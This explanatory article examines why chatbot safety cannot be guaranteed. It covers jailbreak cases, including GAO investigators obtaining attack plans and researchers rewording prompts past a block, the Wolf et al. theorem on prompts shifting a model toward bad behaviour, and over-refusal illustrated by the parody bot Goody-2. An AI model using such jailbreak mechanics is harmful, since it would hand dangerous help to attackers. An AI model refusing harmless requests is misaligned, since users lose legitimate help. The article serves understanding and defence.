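# Why chatbot developers say perfect safety is unattainable

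## What do developers mean when they say no chatbot can be perfectly safe?

A chatbot is a computer program that replies in ordinary language to whatever a person types. The best-known chatbots, OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and SpaceXAI's Grok, are general-purpose, so the same program will help with a tax form, a poem or a chemistry question. Their developers try to prevent harmful answers but tell the public that some will get through. In a 2026 statement on access to its models Fable and Mythos, Anthropic wrote that it suspects "perfect jailbreak resistance is not currently possible for any model provider". A jailbreak is a prompt or series of prompts that gets past a model's safeguards, the measures meant to stop harmful output.

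Developers say no chatbot can be perfectly safe because people can type so many different things and a model can answer in so many ways. The argument is short, but it requires some background on how a chatbot produces a reply.

### From prompt to response

A chatbot writes its answers using a large language model, a program that has learned statistical patterns from huge amounts of text. The model reads and writes in tokens, units that are often a word or part of one. The prompt is everything that goes into the model before it answers: the user's text, the earlier conversation, any files, and instructions from the developer that the user doesn't see. The context window is the largest number of tokens the model can take into account at once.

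The model uses the prompt to compute a probability for each token that could come next. The software picks one, appends it, and repeats the calculation on the longer text until the answer is complete. *AI chatbots can be tricked into misbehaving. Can scientists stop it?*, published by Science News in early 2024, explains that developers don't build in rules of grammar or knowledge of the world. They rely on parameters, which are numbers that training adjusts until the predictions fit the text. The largest models of that time had 100 billion or more parameters, and it is often very hard to work out from them why a model gave a particular answer.

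Chance usually enters when the chatbot picks the next token. If one token has a probability of 90% and another 10%, the chatbot will pick the less likely one in about one run in ten. Because each token feeds into the calculation of the next, the two answers can end up very different. The same prompt can therefore return different responses, as McCallum warned in *Risk Management for AI Chatbots* (2023), a guide for companies, so one good answer in testing doesn't show that every answer to that prompt will be good. Rewording the prompt can also change the response completely.

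A model trained only on internet text will produce whatever would be plausible on the internet, including recipes for poison. Developers therefore train it further by showing it examples of good answers, testing it with trick requests, and adjusting its parameters when it answers badly, until it usually refuses. The model still contains the dangerous knowledge after this training. Sameer Singh, a computer scientist at the University of California, Irvine, told Science News that the training changes only how the model expresses things.

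Refusal training leaves gaps, so developers add classifiers, which are separate and usually smaller models that flag or block harmful prompts or responses. In *Explained*, a newspaper guide to jailbreaks from November 2026, Kumari cites an older Anthropic test with 10,000 jailbreak prompts, in which classifiers cut the share of successful attacks from 86% to 4.4%. Developers also monitor accounts and can restrict or suspend those that look abusive. Layering imperfect safeguards so that one catches what another misses is called defence in depth. Anthropic describes Claude Fable 5's protections this way, saying that each is imperfect alone but that together they make the model very difficult to misuse. The danger that remains with all the layers in place is called residual risk. Developers usually describe it in a system card, a document reporting a model's tests, risks and safeguards at release.

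### The argument in steps

Laid out in order, the reasoning behind statements like Anthropic's runs as follows.

1. Users may enter anything. McCallum's phrase for the range of unsafe inputs is "any stream of human language", which is also the range of all inputs. A programmer can make an ordinary web form safe by neutralising certain characters; McCallum knew of no equally simple treatment for a chatbot.
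2. The model may answer in very many ways, and chance helps decide which.
3. Developers can check only a small part of this. Exhaustive testing, which means checking the system's behaviour on every possible input, is out of reach. What they do instead is red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make the system fail. Anthropic says that its own staff, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and several private organisations spent thousands of hours in total on Fable's safeguards before launch.
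4. The cases that nobody checked may contain failures.
5. So nobody can promise that there are none.

The argument depends most on its fourth step, which experience supports. In May 2026 researchers at Mindgard, a British security company, reported to OpenAI that an innocent-looking instruction could make ChatGPT produce graphic violent images. They believe OpenAI then tried to block the prompt, but they got round the block with minor changes to the wording, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Rushes To Stop ChatGPT Creating Fake 'S\*\* Crime Scene' Images*.

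The last step doesn't follow from the third, though, because it assumes that checking cases is the only way to get a guarantee. An engineer who could prove from a system's design that it never breaks a rule would not need to try every input.

Even if every step of the argument holds, its conclusion is modest and easily mistaken for a stronger one. People tend to use the same words for three different claims.

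**Testing cannot rule failures out.** The five steps support only this claim, which is about what anyone can know. Even if a model were flawless, its developer could not show it by trying prompts. Whether the claim holds in full depends on whether the number of possible prompts and responses rules out a proof of safety, and on what a finite number of tests can show.

**Failures certainly exist.** One example proves this for a particular model, and Anthropic says that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to non-universal jailbreaks, which unlock something narrow. (A universal jailbreak unlocks a wide range of forbidden behaviour; Anthropic said its testers had found none for Fable's cyber capabilities.) But examples from today's models can't show that every possible model must fail. That would take a theorem, so the question here is what the mathematical impossibility results prove.

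The claim is that developers cannot prevent every failure in a chatbot that people still want to use. Bo Li, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, told Science News that "it's never possible to patch every hole". The US Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, reported in 2026 that the National Institute of Standards and Technology and others had found that no AI system can be fully secured. A chatbot that refused every request would avoid some harms entirely, such as helping someone build a bomb, but it would be useless. Making a chatbot more cautious can lead to over-refusal, where it refuses or blocks harmless requests. Anthropic admits that many users already find Fable's safeguards overly broad.

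The word "failures" also blurs the difference between being unable to prevent every failure and being unable to prevent a particular one. Developers regularly prevent particular failures. Whether perfect safety is impossible is a separate question from whether that impossibility excuses a particular harmful answer, and from how developers describe the remaining risk. This distinction mattered in practice when the US government objected to a single jailbreak of Claude Fable 5.

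Anthropic's own sentence is more cautiously worded than any of the three. It applies only to jailbreaks, includes the word "currently", and is phrased as a suspicion.

### Three kinds of failure

A chatbot can fail even when no one is trying to jailbreak it. OpenAI released ChatGPT for Teens, a version with parental controls and extra protections, in August 2026. The Youth AI Safety Institute of Common Sense Media, a group that reviews media for families, tried more than 4,000 prompts before and after the launch. As Indiana Public Media reported in *ChatGPT for Teens rated unacceptable risk* (2026), the chatbot failed to point teenagers to crisis help in more than a quarter of the cases where it should have. The testers also used explicit prompts about suicide, self-harm and eating disorders on more than a dozen new accounts, in sessions of up to an hour, and no parent account received an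 alert. OpenAI answered that alerts start only three hours after a parent links the accounts. Common Sense said that some of the test accounts fell inside that window, but not all. Plain prompts of the sort the product was supposed to handle were enough to expose these failures.

A long conversation can also drift. The earlier conversation goes back into the model with each new message, so by its two-hundredth reply the model is responding to a text that no tester has tried, most of it written by the user and the chatbot. Microsoft capped the length of conversations in its Bing chatbot in early 2023 to stop users from defeating its safeguards, according to Axios' *The public loves trying to push chatbots over the edge* (2023). More serious cases involve users who were not trying to get around the safeguards. Fair Observer's *No Guardrails in the Ocean, No Safeguards for AI*, an opinion piece,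 mentions suicides after prolonged use of chatbots, and lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT encouraged users who had disclosed suicidal thoughts when it should have directed them to help. Those are allegations, and they do not establish that length was the cause. Length does not always weaken safeguards, since the four parental alerts that Common Sense did receive in its wider testing came from accounts with longer histories.

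Some attackers search for ways around a chatbot's safeguards. In spring 2026, GAO staff posed as ordinary customers and asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok for plans for a bombing or an attack on the electrical grid, using one scenario for each chatbot. Safeguards on all four responded by refusing requests, removing text or suspending accounts. GAO reported in *Artificial Intelligence*, released in November 2026, that it got past them with common techniques, which it has not published, and obtained usable information from each chatbot in under 12 hours. Anthropic told GAO that it designs its safeguards assuming that "any single protection can be defeated", according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test*.

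These cases need two different measures. Average-case safety is how rarely a system fails on prompts from some stated population. It is usually measured by the failure rate, the share of responses to a stated set of prompts that break a stated safety rule. Snap, for example, said in 2023 that its My AI chatbot returned undesired content in 0.01% of its responses. Even a rate that low can produce many failures when a chatbot has many users. GAO noted in October 2024 that one developer claimed more than 200 million weekly users for a single model. If each of them had received one response a week, and Snap's rate had applied, more than 20,000 people a week would have received undesired content.

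A system is safe in the worst case if no prompt can make it fail, or if nobody can find one that does. GAO tested for this kind of safety by running one scenario per chatbot. It got every chatbot to fail, which is enough to show that such prompts existed. The test does not show how often the chatbots fail. MeriTalk reported in *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* that GAO agreed with Anthropic that its trials were too few for statistics or for comparisons between products.

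A low failure rate protects ordinary users much better than it protects against attackers, because attackers keep trying. If a safeguard fails once in every hundred attempts, and each attempt is independent, a person who asks once has a 1% chance of getting a harmful answer. Someone who makes 300 attempts succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. Real attempts are not independent, because attackers learn from refusals and developers suspend accounts, but GAO's experience is consistent with this pattern. GAO got its plan even though the safeguards, by one company's count, did well on average. The company counted more than 300 of GAO's prompts and told the agency that a third had received benign answers, a third refusals and a third redirections to something less harmful.

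Drift over long conversations complicates both measures. A failure rate computed from single questions leaves those conversations out, so it could be accurate for single questions but a poor guide to how often the chatbot fails with someone who talks to it every night for months.

"Perfectly safe" is a worst-case standard. A developer who says no chatbot can meet it is conceding that some prompt may produce a harmful response, but is not saying how its chatbot usually responds to a distressed teenager.

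### What counts as safe

People agree that some chatbot responses are failures, but they disagree about whether others are harmful at all. Axios noted in 2023 that some conservatives saw limits on hate speech, racism and homophobia as political bias. In October 2026 a former employee of SpaceX's AI unit told New York City councillors that the company had considered "tasteful nudity" acceptable, and the council's speaker, Julie Menin, called that shocking and totally unacceptable, according to Swissinfo's *Nueva York considera «inaceptables» las explicaciones de SpaceX*. SpaceX itself seems ambivalent. It offers a "Spicy" mode in Grok for sexual images and an "Unhinged" mode with a combative voice, but it listed both as regulatory and reputational risks in a filing for investors, Gizmodo reported.

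Even if people agreed about the content, safety would remain difficult because the same answer can help one person and endanger another. A nurse and a person planning suicide may ask the same question about a lethal dose. Under OpenAI's published rules, its models should refuse when the context indicates illicit intent, even if the same information would be fine in another context. The safety of an answer therefore depends partly on the purposes of a user whom the model cannot see and who may lie. Kevin Walsh of GAO said that working out the motive behind a question is "currently beyond this technology".

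According to GAO, the plans in its own test contained no new information, but the chatbots cut work that might have taken weeks or months to hours. Anthropic objected that GAO had never measured what a person could have done without a chatbot, so nobody could say how much the chatbots had contributed. OpenAI asked where the details had come from, since the investigators had also used outside sources and their own experience. GAO has the stronger case on whether the safeguards failed, because they were meant to withhold such help and did not. Anthropic's objection still applies to how much harm that failure would have done.

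Failures also differ in severity, since a jailbreak may unlock anything from minor bad behaviour to a wide range of harmful output. Anthropic observed in 2026 that developers and governments had no agreed way to describe the difference. In November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Anthropic, published a first attempt at a shared scale. According to Kumari, it scores a jailbreak on what new capability it unlocks, how broad that capability is, and how easy the jailbreak is to use and to find. The scale covers only cybersecurity, and the Forum is still collecting comments.

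"Failure" in the fourth step of the argument has no fixed meaning until someone writes a rule defining it. A computer scientist writing in Westword's *White House Wants to Vet Powerful AI Models for Risks* found it difficult even to define what measures would make models safe to use. The choice of rule also changes how many failures a company reports. If two companies ran identical models on identical prompts and only one permitted nudity, that company would report fewer failures.

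## Does the number of possible prompts and responses rule out a proof of safety?

The number of possible prompts and responses does not rule out a proof of safety. There are far too many prompts to check one at a time, but programmers can prove things about even larger collections. A general chatbot currently can't be proved safe because nobody has defined a harmful answer precisely enough to prove that a chatbot never gives one, and nobody can trace how billions of learned numbers turn a prompt into a response.

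### How many prompts there are

Suppose a model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. Each token added to a prompt multiplies the number of possible prompts by 100,000, so the number of possible 20-token prompts is 10¹⁰⁰, or 1 followed by a hundred zeros. This figure is a little misleading, because nearly all of those prompts are gibberish that no user would type.

The American mathematician Claude Shannon found a way to estimate how many texts of a given length are plausible English rather than gibberish. Around 1950 he had people guess the next letter of a text, and from their guesses he estimated that each character carries only about one bit of information, as much as the answer to one yes-or-no question. At that rate, every extra character doubles the number of plausible texts, whereas it would multiply the number by 27 if all 26 letters and the space were equally likely.

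Twenty tokens of English come to roughly 80 characters, so there are about 2⁸⁰, or 1.2 × 10²⁴, plausible prompts of that length. A computer that checked a billion of them every second would need about 38 million years. In the same time, a computer a thousand times faster could cover prompts only ten characters longer. The estimate also leaves out the odd strings an attacker could type.

Most of what people send to chatbots is much longer than 80 characters, and some of it isn't text.

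| What the model receives | Assumption | Possible versions |
|---|---|---|
| 80 characters of English | one bit per character | about 10²⁴ |
| 20 tokens | any token may follow any other | 10¹⁰⁰ |
| A conversation of 200 messages, 80 characters each | one bit per character | a number with about 4,800 digits |
| An image of 100 by 100 pixels | 24 bits of colour per pixel | a number with about 72,000 digits |
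| A full context window of a million tokens | any token may follow any other | 1 followed by 5 million zeros |

The software chooses each token partly by chance, so each prompt has many possible responses to check. A response of 500 tokens can take 10²⁵⁰⁰ forms, and the model gives each one at least a tiny probability unless the software rules out the least likely tokens. The developer could make the software always pick the most probable token, which would leave one response per prompt, but this wouldn't reduce the number of prompts.

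Tools such as web search don't increase the number of possible prompts and responses, because search results must still fit into the context window. But when a chatbot reads a web page, its prompt includes text from strangers whom neither the user nor the developer chose. If the chatbot can send emails or run programs, a response that looks harmless on the screen may do damage elsewhere.

A chatbot's context window holds a limited number of tokens, so the number of possible prompts is finite, although people usually call it infinite. The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out that testing every input proves a program correct when the number of inputs is finite. Exhaustive testing of a chatbot is therefore possible in principle, but there are far too many prompts to do it in practice.

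### How a proof covers cases that nobody checks

Programmers faced this problem long before chatbots. In *Notes on Structured Programming*, the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra described a machine at his university with a circuit for multiplying two 27-bit numbers. There are 2⁵⁴ such multiplications, and each took tens of microseconds, so testing them all would have taken more than 10,000 years. The circuit would perform only a negligible fraction of them in its working life, but nobody knew in advance which ones, so every result had to be correct.

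Dijkstra concluded that nobody could establish this by looking only at the circuit's inputs and outputs. From this he drew his remark that tests can reveal "the presence of bugs" but never "their absence". He meant it as a reason to stop relying on tests and reason from the mechanism's internal structure, although the remark sounds like the chatbot developers' argument when quoted alone.

A sorting program illustrates such reasoning. One simple method takes the items of a list in turn and slides each one to the left until it meets an item no larger than itself. The first item alone is already in order. If the first ten items are in order and the program slides the eleventh into its place, then the first eleven are in order. The same is true for any other number in place of ten, so the program must finish with the whole list in order, whatever its length. The program only moves items, so it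 can't lose or add any.

Mathematicians call this induction, and Dijkstra knew of no other pattern of reasoning that could deal with loops in a program. A few sentences of induction cover every possible list, even though there are infinitely many lists because a list can be any length. The number of possible prompts is finite, so its size alone does not rule out a proof of safety.

The proof did need a precise specification, which here requires the output to contain the same items as the input, in order. It also needed a program whose steps a person or a proof-checking program can follow.

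A chatbot can meet both conditions if it does little enough. In early 2024 the Los Angeles art studio Brain released Goody-2, a parody chatbot that refuses every request. When radio presenters asked it whether the moon is made of cheese, it declined to answer on the ground that the discussion could mislead people who took it literally, according to KUNC's *Introducing the new chatbot called Goody-2. What does it do* (2024). It wouldn't tell a Wired reporter why the sky is blue, because the answer might lead someone to stare at the sun, as quoted in Language Log's *Goody-2 and the Luddite Bots*. One of its creators, Mike Lacher, advertises a score of 0% on accuracy tests and says it answered more than half a million messages in its first two weeks.

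Lacher told Wired, as quoted on a University of Nottingham blog, that Goody-2 offered a large language model with "absolutely zero risk". He was joking, and strictly speaking he couldn't have proved it, because Goody-2 makes up a new excuse for each question. An even simpler program could answer every prompt with the same sentence of refusal. Anyone could read that sentence and know, without testing the program, that it would never explain how to build a bomb, whatever people typed. The program would still break other safety rules, such as one requiring chatbots to direct a suicidal teenager to help, unless its sentence included a helpline number.

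### What a general chatbot lacks

Proving that a useful chatbot is safe would require a definition of "safe" that can be used in a proof. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), which argues for proofs of safety, gives the chatbot as an example of how hard such a definition can be to write. Suppose the rule is that the chatbot must never give harmful advice. Whether advice turns out to be harmful depends on facts that are not in the text, such as who follows the advice, their state of health and what else they have at home. A formal version of the rule would need a detailed model of those facts.

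A weaker rule would only require that the chatbot never give advice it "believes" to be harmful. Checking this would take a reliable way to read a model's beliefs, which is also an unsolved problem. Both versions of the rule also depend on a definition of harm, and people disagree about what counts as harm.

Misinformation raises the same difficulty. Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), pointed out that a user might post a chatbot's response on social media, put it in a political speech or email it to a stranger. The developer can't know in advance which, so it's unclear whose minds a model of the consequences would have to include. Even a genuine photograph can mislead people when someone shows it out of context.

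A proof could replace "harmful" with something measurable, such as a list of forbidden words or a classifier's score, but it would then apply only to that measure. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a measure which tracks harm well in ordinary use can stop tracking it once a system starts optimising for the measure. This is known as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. For example, a chatbot that learns to keep its harm score low may learn to write harmful answers that still get a low score.

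The other difficulty is the structure of the models. Developers can see every number inside them, an advantage over someone testing Dijkstra's multiplier without a circuit diagram. But those numbers come from training, and no engineer gave any of them a function that somebody else could state and check. Anwar, Saparov and colleagues (2024), in *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*, use "assurance" for any way of providing evidence that a system is safe, a much lower bar than proof. They consider even that difficult for every system built on deep learning, and more so for language models because of their scale and the breadth of what they can do. One of the 18 challenges they list is that the tools for explaining a model's behaviour are either missing or don't faithfully describe what happens inside it.

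Formal verification, the branch of computer science that proves properties of programs, has methods for neural networks. Many of them work with ranges. If an artificial neuron computes 2x − y, and x and y can each be anything from 0 to 1, its output must lie between −1 and 2. That one calculation covers infinitely many inputs, and a verifier can carry the resulting range through the network layer by layer. If the final range stays inside the safe region, the proof is complete.

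Ranges don't record how neurons' values depend on each other. If two neurons both pass on x, the difference between them is always 0, but a calculation that knows only that each lies between 0 and 1 will put the difference anywhere from −1 to 1. These overestimates build up from layer to layer until the final range is too wide to prove anything. More careful methods keep the range tight by splitting the problem into cases, but the number of cases can grow very quickly.

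These and related methods work best on machines with a narrow job. Dalrymple and colleagues mention guarantees that a robot will probably avoid collisions and that a drone's controller will keep it within a safe region. Those specifications concern positions and speeds. But Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a software-testing tool used by about a million programmers, said in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that even a very small language model, with a few billion parameters, is "wildly larger" than verification tools can usefully handle. He added that computers round their numbers, so a proof that treats the parameters as exact applies to a slightly different machine from the one that runs. This was his personal opinion, and he offered no measurements. However, the largest chatbots are many times that size, so they would still be too large to verify unless his estimate was far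 off.

Of the two obstacles the missing specification seems the more stubborn. Faster computers and cleverer methods may eventually cope with large networks, but somebody would still have to tell them what to prove. Where a rule is precise, on the other hand, the size of the network may not matter at all. If the rule is that a chatbot must never print a certain password, a few lines of ordinary code can inspect each response and delete the password whenever it appears. A programmer can prove that those lines work without knowing anything about the model. The code won't notice if the model spells the password backwards, because the rule said nothing about that. (There are also theorems about what filters cannot do in general.)

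### Proving each answer safe

Dalrymple and colleagues want to build on this idea. Their paper, whose 17 authors include the prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, is the main statement of the view that developers of powerful AI should do more than test it. They compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better engineering theory has since brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. They also note that users got round ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release, despite months of detailed evaluation.

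A system that is "guaranteed safe" in the paper's sense has three parts besides the AI itself. A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification, given the world model, or at least a proven upper limit on the probability that it doesn't. The paper ranks verifiers from level 0, which offers no measurable assurance, to level 10, which produces a proof short enough for people to read. Ad hoc testing counts as level 1. Strong guarantees start at level 8, where the verifier works through the possible cases using a formula to calculate how much remains uncovered.

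In this scheme, the verifier can check the AI's output instead of the AI itself, so nobody has to prove anything about 10¹⁰⁰ prompts. The verifier checks each answer that the model actually gives and blocks any that it can't prove safe. The model can remain as hard to understand as it is now. One of the paper's examples is translating software from one programming language to another. A language model writes the translation, and the verifier tries to prove that the new program does the same thing as the old one and has none of certain security flaws. If the model writes nonsense, the proof fails and nobody uses the translation. Checking a finished proof is also much easier than finding one, and the authors say that a few hundred lines of code written by people can do the checking.

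This solves much, if not all, of the structure problem. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that the specification problem remains, and they expect specifications to become harder to write as systems become more general. Their worked examples include self-driving cars, a medical diagnosis agent and the screening of DNA orders, but no general chatbot.

Critics doubt that the scheme would work even in easier cases. Dickson argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, while harm happens in the physical world. Engineers formally verified the software that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. This guaranteed that bugs in the code would not make the software fail, but not that the rover would land, or even that a short circuit would not stop the computer. Dickson cites an analysis in which software accounts for about 20% of the risk to Mars missions, so perfect code would still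 leave the other 80%. Hatfield-Dodds similarly objects that the three-part scheme moves the problem without solving it, because somebody still has to show that the world model matches the world. He would rather spend the time thinking directly about what could go wrong.

One of the paper's co-authors answered both critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. The co-author accepts that no model of the world is perfect, but says that a model can be vague and still be right. For example, if a model predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees, and that is true, an engineer can use the prediction in a proof without knowing the exact temperature. The co-author also rejects the idea that the only options are total certainty and mere estimates, since one can prove that the probability of a failure is at most 1%. If the real system behaves in a way the model didn't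 predict, a monitor can detect this and switch to a more cautious mode.

Part of the disagreement is over how much the proposal promises. A comment under Dickson's post objects that he demands a simulation of whole human bodies, with some 36 trillion cells each, to show that a strand of DNA is harmless. That objection seems right, because the paper also suggests something more modest, a DNA machine that provably cannot make certain known pathogens. But the modest version works because someone can list the pathogens, and there is no similar list of the ways a conversation can hurt someone.

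The defence that a model can be vague but true works well for temperatures, but much less well for chatbots, where the uncertain quantity is how the person reading the answer will behave. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest representing people by a set of possible behaviours and requiring the verifier to show that the system is safe for every behaviour in the set. If someone asks a chatbot why the sky is blue, a set wide enough to cover everyone includes the person who hears the explanation, goes outside and stares at the sun, so the verifier must block the explanation. On this reading, the parody chatbot Goody-2 is a correct application of the method. The developer can leave such people out of the set, but then the guarantee doesn't cover them.

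A guarantee also becomes weaker as it covers more steps. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the world model has at most an ε chance of being wrong at each step, a guarantee over n steps holds with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For an error rate of one in a thousand over a thousand steps, that lower bound is about 37%. Supporters reply that even short guarantees are useful, because a system can stop when one expires and wait for another. That would suit a factory robot better than a chatbot in a long conversation.

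Supporters also count on AI to reduce the work involved by writing proofs and helping with specifications. For instance, an AI system could look for cases where two candidate definitions of harm give different results, so that people can decide between them. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* leaves open how much AI will help and how soon, and argues that the approach deserves serious investment without claiming that it is certain to succeed.

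### A guarantee for a language model

Some researchers have meanwhile proved theorems about language models by letting another model supply the specification. Safeguards that come with a mathematical guarantee are called certified defences, and a method named InferenceGuard is close to being one. Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*, start from a cost model, a program that scores how harmful a piece of text is. Each new token of a response may add to the cost, and the whole response has a fixed budget, d. Leaving aside a factor that weights costs by when they occur, the software keeps track of what is left of the budget, z, as follows:

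z₀ = d, and zₜ₊₁ = zₜ − (the cost of token t)

The proof relies on giving a response an infinite penalty if z falls to zero. Any way of choosing tokens with even a one-in-a-billion chance of using up the budget would have an infinite average penalty. So if the best way of choosing tokens has a finite average penalty, its probability of using up the budget is zero. Mathematicians say that it stays within the budget "almost surely". The argument covers all 10²⁵⁰⁰ responses of 500 tokens without anyone having to check them individually, much as the sorting proof covers all lists.

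A computer can't work with an infinite penalty or find the best of all possible choices, so the working version uses a large finite penalty, generates several candidate continuations at a time, and keeps those that score best. When unfinished responses can't be scored for safety, a small extra network predicts whether the budget will last. Ji and colleagues tried the method on two models with seven billion parameters each. On Beaver, which had already had safety training, every test response stayed within the budget. On Alpaca, which had not, 91.04% did, whereas under the theorem the ideal system's responses always would.

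The guarantee is also narrower than the word "safe" suggests, because it ensures only that the cost model's total will stay under the limit. If the cost model gives a dangerous answer a low score, the user gets that answer and the theorem still holds. Ji and colleagues left jailbreaks for future work, which is a large omission for anyone worried about attackers. The method also makes responses slower, since the software has to write and score text that it then discards. It is a real proof about a language model, and it shows again that the number of possible responses doesn't prevent one. But the hard part of the specification now depends on the cost model, a second neural network that nobody has proved anything about.

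### Making the space smaller

A developer who wants firmer guarantees today can make a chatbot less general, most simply by replacing the text box with buttons. A customer-service program that offers ten buttons at each of four steps has 10,000 possible paths. An employee who spent a minute on each could test them all in about 170 hours, or roughly a month of work. However, a customer whose problem isn't on any of the buttons gets no help.

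Users can still type whatever they like if the replies are fixed. Suppose a model picks the most suitable of 500 replies that the company's staff have written and read. There are as many possible prompts as before, and some may be very strange, but the program can only return one of those 500 texts. None of them explains how to make a bomb, so the program never will. It can still pick the wrong reply, such as telling someone with chest pain to see a doctor within the week, which is dangerous even though the text itself is harmless. Such a program also can't help with tasks that require new text, such as rewriting a letter.

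Constrained output falls between fixed replies and free text. The software lets the model choose only tokens that fit a given form, such as a date or a number within set limits. A hospital might limit the dose that a program can suggest to amounts that are safe for an adult. It is easy to prove that the program follows this rule, and the rule is worth having, but a dose within the limit could still harm a child.

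Another approach is to limit the model to one subject. McCallum suggested in 2023 that a company could train its own model on material from a single field, and gave BloombergGPT, a model for finance, as an example. A model trained on no instructions for illegal drugs is unlikely to provide them. But McCallum admitted that most companies lacked the skills and computing power to do this. A model trained only on finance also won't be much good for anything else. Most companies would find it cheaper to take a general model and instruct it to answer only finance questions. That model still contains the dangerous knowledge, and something has to decide which questions count as finance. A classifier will sometimes allow questions it should block and block questions it should allow. Plain word filters make the same mistakes, and McCallum noted that social media moderators know them for letting things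 through and for blocking a lot that is harmless.

A company can also restrict access, for example to licensed doctors who have verified their identity. This doesn't change the number of possible prompts and responses, but it helps because doctors using the system for work have less reason to attack it, and because the company knows more about who is asking. Everyone else can't use the system, including people caring for a sick relative at home.

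All these restrictions make a general chatbot less useful, often through over-refusal. Goody-2 is the extreme case. It is unclear how much usefulness a chatbot must lose for a given gain in safety. Anwar and colleagues include the trade-off between safety and performance among their 18 challenges because researchers understand it poorly, and they list how fundamental it is as an open question. Some of the loss may come from crude safeguards that better ones could replace.

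Developers can also restrict only a chatbot's tools, using ordinary code to stop it from spending more than a set sum or from sending an email until the user has clicked a button. If the code is correct and nothing else gives access to the money, no prompt can cause a larger payment, because the limit isn't part of the model. Such rules are precise enough for developers to prove that the code enforces them, but they apply much more easily to what a chatbot does than to what it says.

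## What do the mathematical impossibility results show?

Computer scientists have proved that certain kinds of chatbot safeguards fail under certain assumptions, but none of their theorems shows that every possible chatbot must fail. One paper claims to prove this, but its proof doesn't support the claim.

No correct theorem can prove that a program that responds to every prompt with the same refusal gives harmful answers. A theorem that harmful answers are unavoidable must therefore rest on an assumption that this program doesn't meet, and identifying that assumption helps show which chatbots the theorem covers.

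### A prompt that shifts the odds

Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, treat a language model as a mixture of two sources of text, one well behaved and one badly behaved. The idea comes from how models learn. Their training text contains both courteous answers and abusive rants, and a model that has learned to imitate both can produce either. In symbols:

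P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

Here P is the probability the model assigns to a text, and P₋ and P₊ are the text's probabilities under the badly behaved and well-behaved sources. The weight of the bad source before any prompt is α, which safety training makes small. A function B scores each sentence from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good) on one kind of behaviour, such as politeness. The model's overall score is the average over the sentences it produces.

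A prompt changes the weights, because the model continues whatever text it has been given. If the prompt looks much more like the work of the bad source than of the good one, the continuation will probably come from the bad source too. The size of the change follows from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability in the light of evidence:

new odds of the bad source = old odds × P₋(prompt) / P₊(prompt)

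Suppose the bad source starts with odds of one to a million, and each sentence of the prompt is 100 times more likely under the bad source than under the good one. After three sentences the odds are even, and after five they are 10,000 to one in favour of the bad source.

The theorem turns this into a length. Let β be the least amount, on a logarithmic scale, by which each further sentence of bad text favours the bad source on average. Let γ be a negative mark that the bad source's average never exceeds, whatever the prompt. Then for any small number ε there is a prompt that brings the whole model's average mark below γ + ε, and it needs no more than this many sentences:

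(1/β) × (log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

Because α is inside a logarithm, making it smaller helps little. If α is one in a billion, β is 5 and ε is 0.1, five sentences are enough for an attack. If further training makes α a thousand times smaller, the attacker needs fewer than two extra sentences. Generating 1,000 responses and showing the user only the best one has the same effect on the formula. Hidden instructions from the developer help in proportion to their length. In a conversation, the model's own refusals also count as well-behaved text, so an attacker has to outweigh them too.

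Wolf and colleagues tested this on Llama 2, a model from Meta, using traits such as disagreeableness and hostility to immigration. They estimated that log 1/α was between 18 and 30 and β between 5 and 20, which would put the required prompt at roughly one to seven sentences. In their tests, the model's behaviour deteriorated within a few sentences, at about the rate the theory predicted. But nobody can extract the bad source from a real model, so they substituted a copy of Llama 2 that they had trained to behave badly. They also tested traits such as disagreeableness, which is very different from producing a plan for a bombing.

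The paper also reports that β was only about a fifth as large in a model without safety training, and a larger β shortens the prompt that an attacker needs. If the difference holds up, safety training may make bad behaviour rarer but also easier to single out. The paper presents this as a conjecture.

The theorem does not apply to the program that always refuses, because that program has no bad source. Its α is zero, and the theorem requires α to be greater than zero. Wolf and colleagues therefore limit their conclusion to training that weakens a behaviour "but does not remove it altogether".

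The theorem applies only if the bad source behaves badly on average after every possible prompt, and its text remains distinguishable from the good source's text however long the prompt becomes. Ordinary language models give almost any response at least a tiny probability, but that alone doesn't meet these conditions. If a model's well-behaved part gave hostile prompts the same probability as the bad part did, and answered them with refusals, the ratio in Bayes' rule would stay close to 1 and a hostile prompt would hardly change the odds. The theorem doesn't rule out training a model to be like this.

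A finite context window makes little difference. In principle it protects the model if the necessary prompt is too long to fit, and Wolf and colleagues mention limits on prompt length as a possible guardrail. But a million-token window holds about 50,000 sentences of 20 tokens each. If β is 5, the formula gives a longer prompt than that only when α has more than 100,000 zeros after the decimal point.

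The theorem also covers only the model itself, not separate classifiers that read the prompt or the response, or staff who suspend abusive accounts.

### Learning from the prompt

In *The Alignment Problem in Context* (2023), the philosopher Raphaël Millière offered an explanation of the same weakness that doesn't rely on a theorem. A language model can learn a task from its prompt alone. Given three product reviews marked "positive" or "negative", it will mark a fourth without any change to its parameters. Researchers call this in-context learning, and it is a large part of why one program is useful for so many jobs.

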